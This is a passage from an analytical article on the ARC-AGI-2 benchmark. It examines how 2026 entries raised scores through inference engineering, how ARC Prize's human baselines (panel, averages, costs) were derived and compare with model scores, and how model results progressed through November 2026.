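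A system can therefore solve about nine in ten ARC-AGI-2 tasks without a leak of the hidden tasks, so leaks are also a less likely explanation for the high commercial scores. The result is not evidence for or against the kind of overfitting ARC Prize described, because the private tasks closely match the public ones and entrants openly train on ARC-like puzzles as much as they like.

### Was the remaining gap an engineering problem?

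In December 2025, ARC Prize judged that engineering had become the main obstacle to reaching the accuracy that the Grand Prize required, while efficiency still depended on new science and ideas. Its judgement about accuracy has held up well.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes an example of such engineering in detail. Entries in 2026 again had 12 hours on four small graphics processors. In that time, Qwen3.8-27B can generate about 21 million tokens, or 62,000 for each of roughly 340 test grids. That is enough for one long chain of reasoning per grid but not two, so the team's software gave every grid a long first attempt before starting any second one. It also had the model write a short program after each answer and checked the program on the demonstrations. The score rose from 26.8% to 44.0%, about what ARC Prize had measured for the model with no time limit. The team had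 also trained the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but most of the gain came from how they ran it.

Their best result, 56.7%, came from the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. This model consists mostly of small sub-networks called "experts", and only a few of them process each token. Removing the less useful experts freed enough memory to work on more tasks at once.

ARC Prize was too pessimistic about efficiency, at least on this benchmark. The winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year under the same time and hardware limits, which had kept NVARC's cost to about $0.20 per task.

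It is harder to say whether this happened without new science. Entrants in 2026 could start from open-weight models far better than any available a year before, and new ideas may have gone into training those models. ARC Prize's example of a missing idea was a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. High scores on tasks this similar to the public ones can't show whether anyone has found one.

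## How the scores compare with human performance

The launch table for ARC-AGI-2 lists two human scores from the same study: 100% for a human panel and 60% for the average person. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model of 2025, scored 54.2%, about 46 points below the panel and six points below the average person.

### The San Diego study

In early 2025 ARC Prize brought 407 members of the public to a conference room in San Diego to work on candidate tasks at computers. Some came more than once, for a total of 515 sessions of 90 minutes each. ARC Prize paid $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each task solved.

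The participants made 13,405 attempts on 1,417 tasks, about 33 per person. An attempt here means one person's try at one test grid. As with the models, it could include two answers.

People spent an average of about 2.3 minutes on a task, according to Chollet and colleagues. The foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives a time of about 5 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. The 5-minute figure can't be an average over the whole study, because all the sessions together lasted about 46,000 minutes, which is less than 3.5 minutes per attempt even without breaks. It may apply only to the harder tasks.

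Participants also filled in a survey about their background, habits and state of mind. None of the demographic factors clearly predicted how well they did, so specialist training probably doesn't help much. However, the participants were not a random sample of the public, because they had signed up for a paid puzzle session and 30% of those who registered never turned up.

### Why the panel's score is 100%

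ARC Prize kept only evaluation tasks that at least two people had solved, so the human panel as a whole would have scored 100% no matter how badly the average person did.

Nobody took the whole test, so no individual scored 100%. At 2.3 minutes per task, an evaluation set of 120 tasks would take 4.6 hours, or about three full sessions.

The rule is also looser than it sounds, because a person counted as having solved a task after getting just one of its test grids right. If a task had two grids, it is possible that nobody solved both.

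Some very hard tasks must have passed by luck. If each of n people has an independent chance q of solving a task, the chance that at least two of them solve it is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

A task that only one person in nine can solve, tested on nine people, would have a 26% chance of getting into the benchmark. The panel would get full marks on the tasks that got in.

A panel score near 100% is also to be expected whenever the average person does fairly well. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning by analogy, used the same two-solver measure but kept the tasks that fewer than two people solved. Of its 200 tasks, 96% were solved by at least two people, while the average participant solved 69%. If six people each had a 69% chance of solving any given task, the formula predicts that at least two would solve it 99% of the time, which is close to the observed 96%.

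Models don't get this advantage in the official scores, because each score comes from a single system. The closest equivalent to a panel of models in 2025 was Land's system, which pooled answers from three companies' models. At least one of its answers was right on 145 of 167 public test grids, or 87%. Requiring one correct answer is an easier standard than requiring two people to solve a task, and the system produced 29 answers per grid, more than a handful of people would give. Even so, much of the 46-point gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and the human panel came from comparing one model with many people.

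The launch table also lists a panel score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize did not select the ARC-AGI-1 tasks by the two-solver rule, so the slightly higher panel score for ARC-AGI-2 does not show that the newer benchmark is easier for people. Two people tried all 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and scored 97% and 98%, but there are no such individual scores on a complete set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

### Which average to use

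ARC Prize has published several averages for individual people. They differ mainly because they cover different tasks.

| Figure | Where it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Launch table, March 2025 | The average person, on the semi-private set according to the table's footnote |
| 62% | Technical report | All 13,405 attempts, including those on tasks that ARC Prize later dropped |
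| 66% | Official repository | The public evaluation tasks |
| 75% | Technical report | Test grids in the final benchmark, including the easier training tasks |

For a comparison with models, the 62% is too low because it counts failures on tasks that were left out of the benchmark, and the 75% is too high because people found the training tasks easier.

The 60% in the launch table and the 66% in ARC Prize's repository are hard to reconcile, because people should do almost equally well on the matched semi-private and public sets. The 60% may be an early figure, since ARC Prize published it two months before the technical report. It may also include only people who solved every grid in a task. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* counts 172 test grids in the 120 public tasks, so this stricter measure could easily be several points lower.

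ARC Prize said at launch that the new benchmark kept "the same relative ease for humans". Its table gives similar human averages, 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, but they can't show that the benchmarks are equally easy because the people, rules and task selection differed. The ARC-AGI-1 average comes from *H-ARC* (2024), which tested online workers on the public tasks and estimated that the true average lay between 55.9% and 68.9%. Those workers had up to three attempts, and nobody had removed the tasks that most of them failed. The tenfold difference in solving time suggests that ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people too.

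### An outside estimate of 53% or lower

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a December 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that the average was lower than any of ARC Prize's figures. A chart in the technical report shows how many people solved each task. For the semi-private set, the post's author read off an average of about 4.8 solvers. ARC Prize says that nine or ten people tried each task on average, which gives

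4.8 / 10 = 48%  or  4.8 / 9 = 53%

The post first estimated the average participant's score at about 48% and later revised this to 53% or lower. On that estimate, GPT-5.2 had already reached the participants' average.

The estimate probably divides by too many people. The 13,405 attempts spread over 1,417 tasks come to 9.5 per task, which is presumably where "nine or ten" comes from. But participants made those attempts on individual test grids, and the candidate tasks had 1,848 of them. A person who tried both grids of a task counts twice in the 9.5 but only once among the task's solvers. Dividing by the number of people per grid gives

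13,405 / 1,848 = 7.25  and  4.8 / 7.25 = 66%

This is the same as the figure in the repository.

The training tasks provide a second check. The roughly 350 training tasks in the chart appear to average about 6.4 solvers each, which is 88% of 7.25 people per task. Combining these with the 360 evaluation tasks gives an overall average of 77%, close to the technical report's 75%. With 9.5 people per task, the overall average would be 59%.

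Neither calculation is exact, because the solver counts are readings from a chart and ARC Prize may have tested the evaluation tasks on more people than the other candidates. ARC Prize has since released human testing data on Hugging Face. The right number to divide by is the number of different people who tried each public evaluation task. Until someone publishes that count, 66% is the best estimate of how the average participant did on the evaluation tasks.

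### Why people might do better or worse than the average

The pay encouraged participants to skip hard tasks. They earned $5 per solution in a fixed 90 minutes, so they could earn the most by solving as many tasks as possible. A typical attempt took about 2.3 minutes and succeeded 62% of the time, so it earned about $1.35 per minute. A hard task that took ten minutes and had a 50% chance of success would earn 25 cents per minute. Participants who worked this out would give up early on tasks they could have solved, and the average would understate what people can do when they persist.

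Participants were also new to the puzzles, whereas developers had trained some of the models on ARC tasks. A person who first worked through the 1,000 training tasks would very likely score above 66%, but no published study has tested this.

Ambiguous tasks also lower the human average. If a task's demonstrations fit three rules equally well, even an ideal solver who is allowed two answers will fail a third of the time.

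The way tasks were selected raises the average human score. ARC Prize used the same attempts to choose the tasks and to measure human performance, so tasks on which participants got lucky were more likely to stay. In the earlier example, a task that only 11% of people can solve has an average recorded success rate of 26% when it passes the two-solver rule with nine testers. The effect is much smaller for easier tasks, since nearly all of them would pass anyway.

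It's hard to say which of these effects is largest. The 66% comes from paid newcomers working quickly, and a motivated person with time to think could probably do a good deal better.

### The comparison in December 2025

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%, which was 12 points below the average participant if the true average was 66%, and six points below if it was 60%. Chance could explain a six-point gap, but it is a less likely explanation for a 12-point gap, which is 2.6 standard errors. The human average also has a sampling error, but a smaller one because it covers many people.

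The best single model of 2025 scored close to the average participant, but probably still below. The LessWrong post was a little early to say that AI had surpassed the human baseline, but it was right that the panel's 100% made the models look much further behind ordinary people than they were.

GPT-5.2 Pro's score would not have stood out among the participants' scores. A session had time for about 26 attempts. Someone with a 66% chance of success on each would score between about 47% and 85% in 95% of sessions, by luck alone. Differences in ability must have spread the scores further.

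Poetiq's refinement system scored higher than any single model. Its unverified score of 75% on the public set was nine percentage points above the average for people on the same tasks.

### What a human solution costs

ARC Prize lists people at $17 per task, and GPT-5.2 cost $1.90. The two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing.

At the rates ARC Prize paid, fees for 515 sessions totaled $59,000 to $77,000, and bonuses for about 8,300 successful attempts totaled $42,000. Together, fees and bonuses came to $7.50 to $8.90 per attempt. The candidate tasks had 1.3 test grids on average, so the human cost was roughly $10 to $12 per task attempted and $16 to $19 per task solved. The official figure of $17 is in the second range, which suggests that it is a cost per solved task. For models, ARC Prize divides the total cost by all tasks, solved or not.

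GPT-5.2 was cheaper than people on either basis, at $3.59 per solved task, while GPT-5.2 Pro was more expensive, at $29.00.

ARC Prize set its fee for human participants high enough to attract them, but it believes people could do the work for about $2 to $5 per task. At that rate, GPT-5.2 cost about as much per task as a person in December 2025.

Pricing only the energy a brain uses gives a much lower figure. In a 2026 post, ARC Prize assumed 20 watts for a 90-minute session and electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or 0.6 cents per session. At 26 attempts per session, each would cost about 0.02 cents, thousands of times less than GPT-5.2. But a model's retail price also covers chips, buildings, staff and any profit, so comparing it with electricity alone is unfair in the other direction. The fees are more useful for deciding whether to hire a person or use a model.

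Models have since become cheaper per task than ARC Prize's lower limit for the cost of using people. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cost $0.98 per task in November 2026.

### Scores above the human average in 2026

Google's February 2026 version of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, well above every human average. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's results page.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | Points below the panel | Compared with the 66% average |
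|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | 45.8 | 11.8 below |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | 15.4 | 18.6 above |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 10.8 | 23.2 above |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.5 | 26.5 above |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 5.0 | 29.0 above |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 4.2 | 29.8 above |

The best models now far exceed the average participant, and GPT-6.2 is about four points below the panel, or about five tasks out of 120. Models from two other companies, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (94.2%) and Claude Fable 5.2, are within two points of GPT-6.2.

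Six of the 13 models and versions that ARC Prize added in October and November 2026 scored below 66%. They include Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, at 61.3%, and Reflection's Beam 1.0, at 23.5%.

The LessWrong post's author suggested that some tasks might have several legitimate answers and later, after Deep Think's result, predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 passed that mark by one task. Its score shows that few of the tasks are hopelessly ambiguous, at least for a model that may have learned from public tasks which kinds of rule the designers prefer. ARC-AGI-1 seems more likely to have a ceiling, since ten models listed since June 2026 scored exactly 98.5%.

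Some of the last few points may be due to chance on particular runs. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on the 120 public tasks in July, the model failed six at maximum effort and 11 at high effort, but only three at both settings. Counting a task as solved if either run succeeded would give 97.5%, which is closer to how the human panel's 100% was calculated. At least two people had solved each of the three tasks that Opus 5 failed at both settings.

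Nobody knows whether any one person could match GPT-6.2, because finding out would require someone willing to attempt all 120 tasks. Two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that a very good solver might come close. For the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize compares models with the median person who completed each level.
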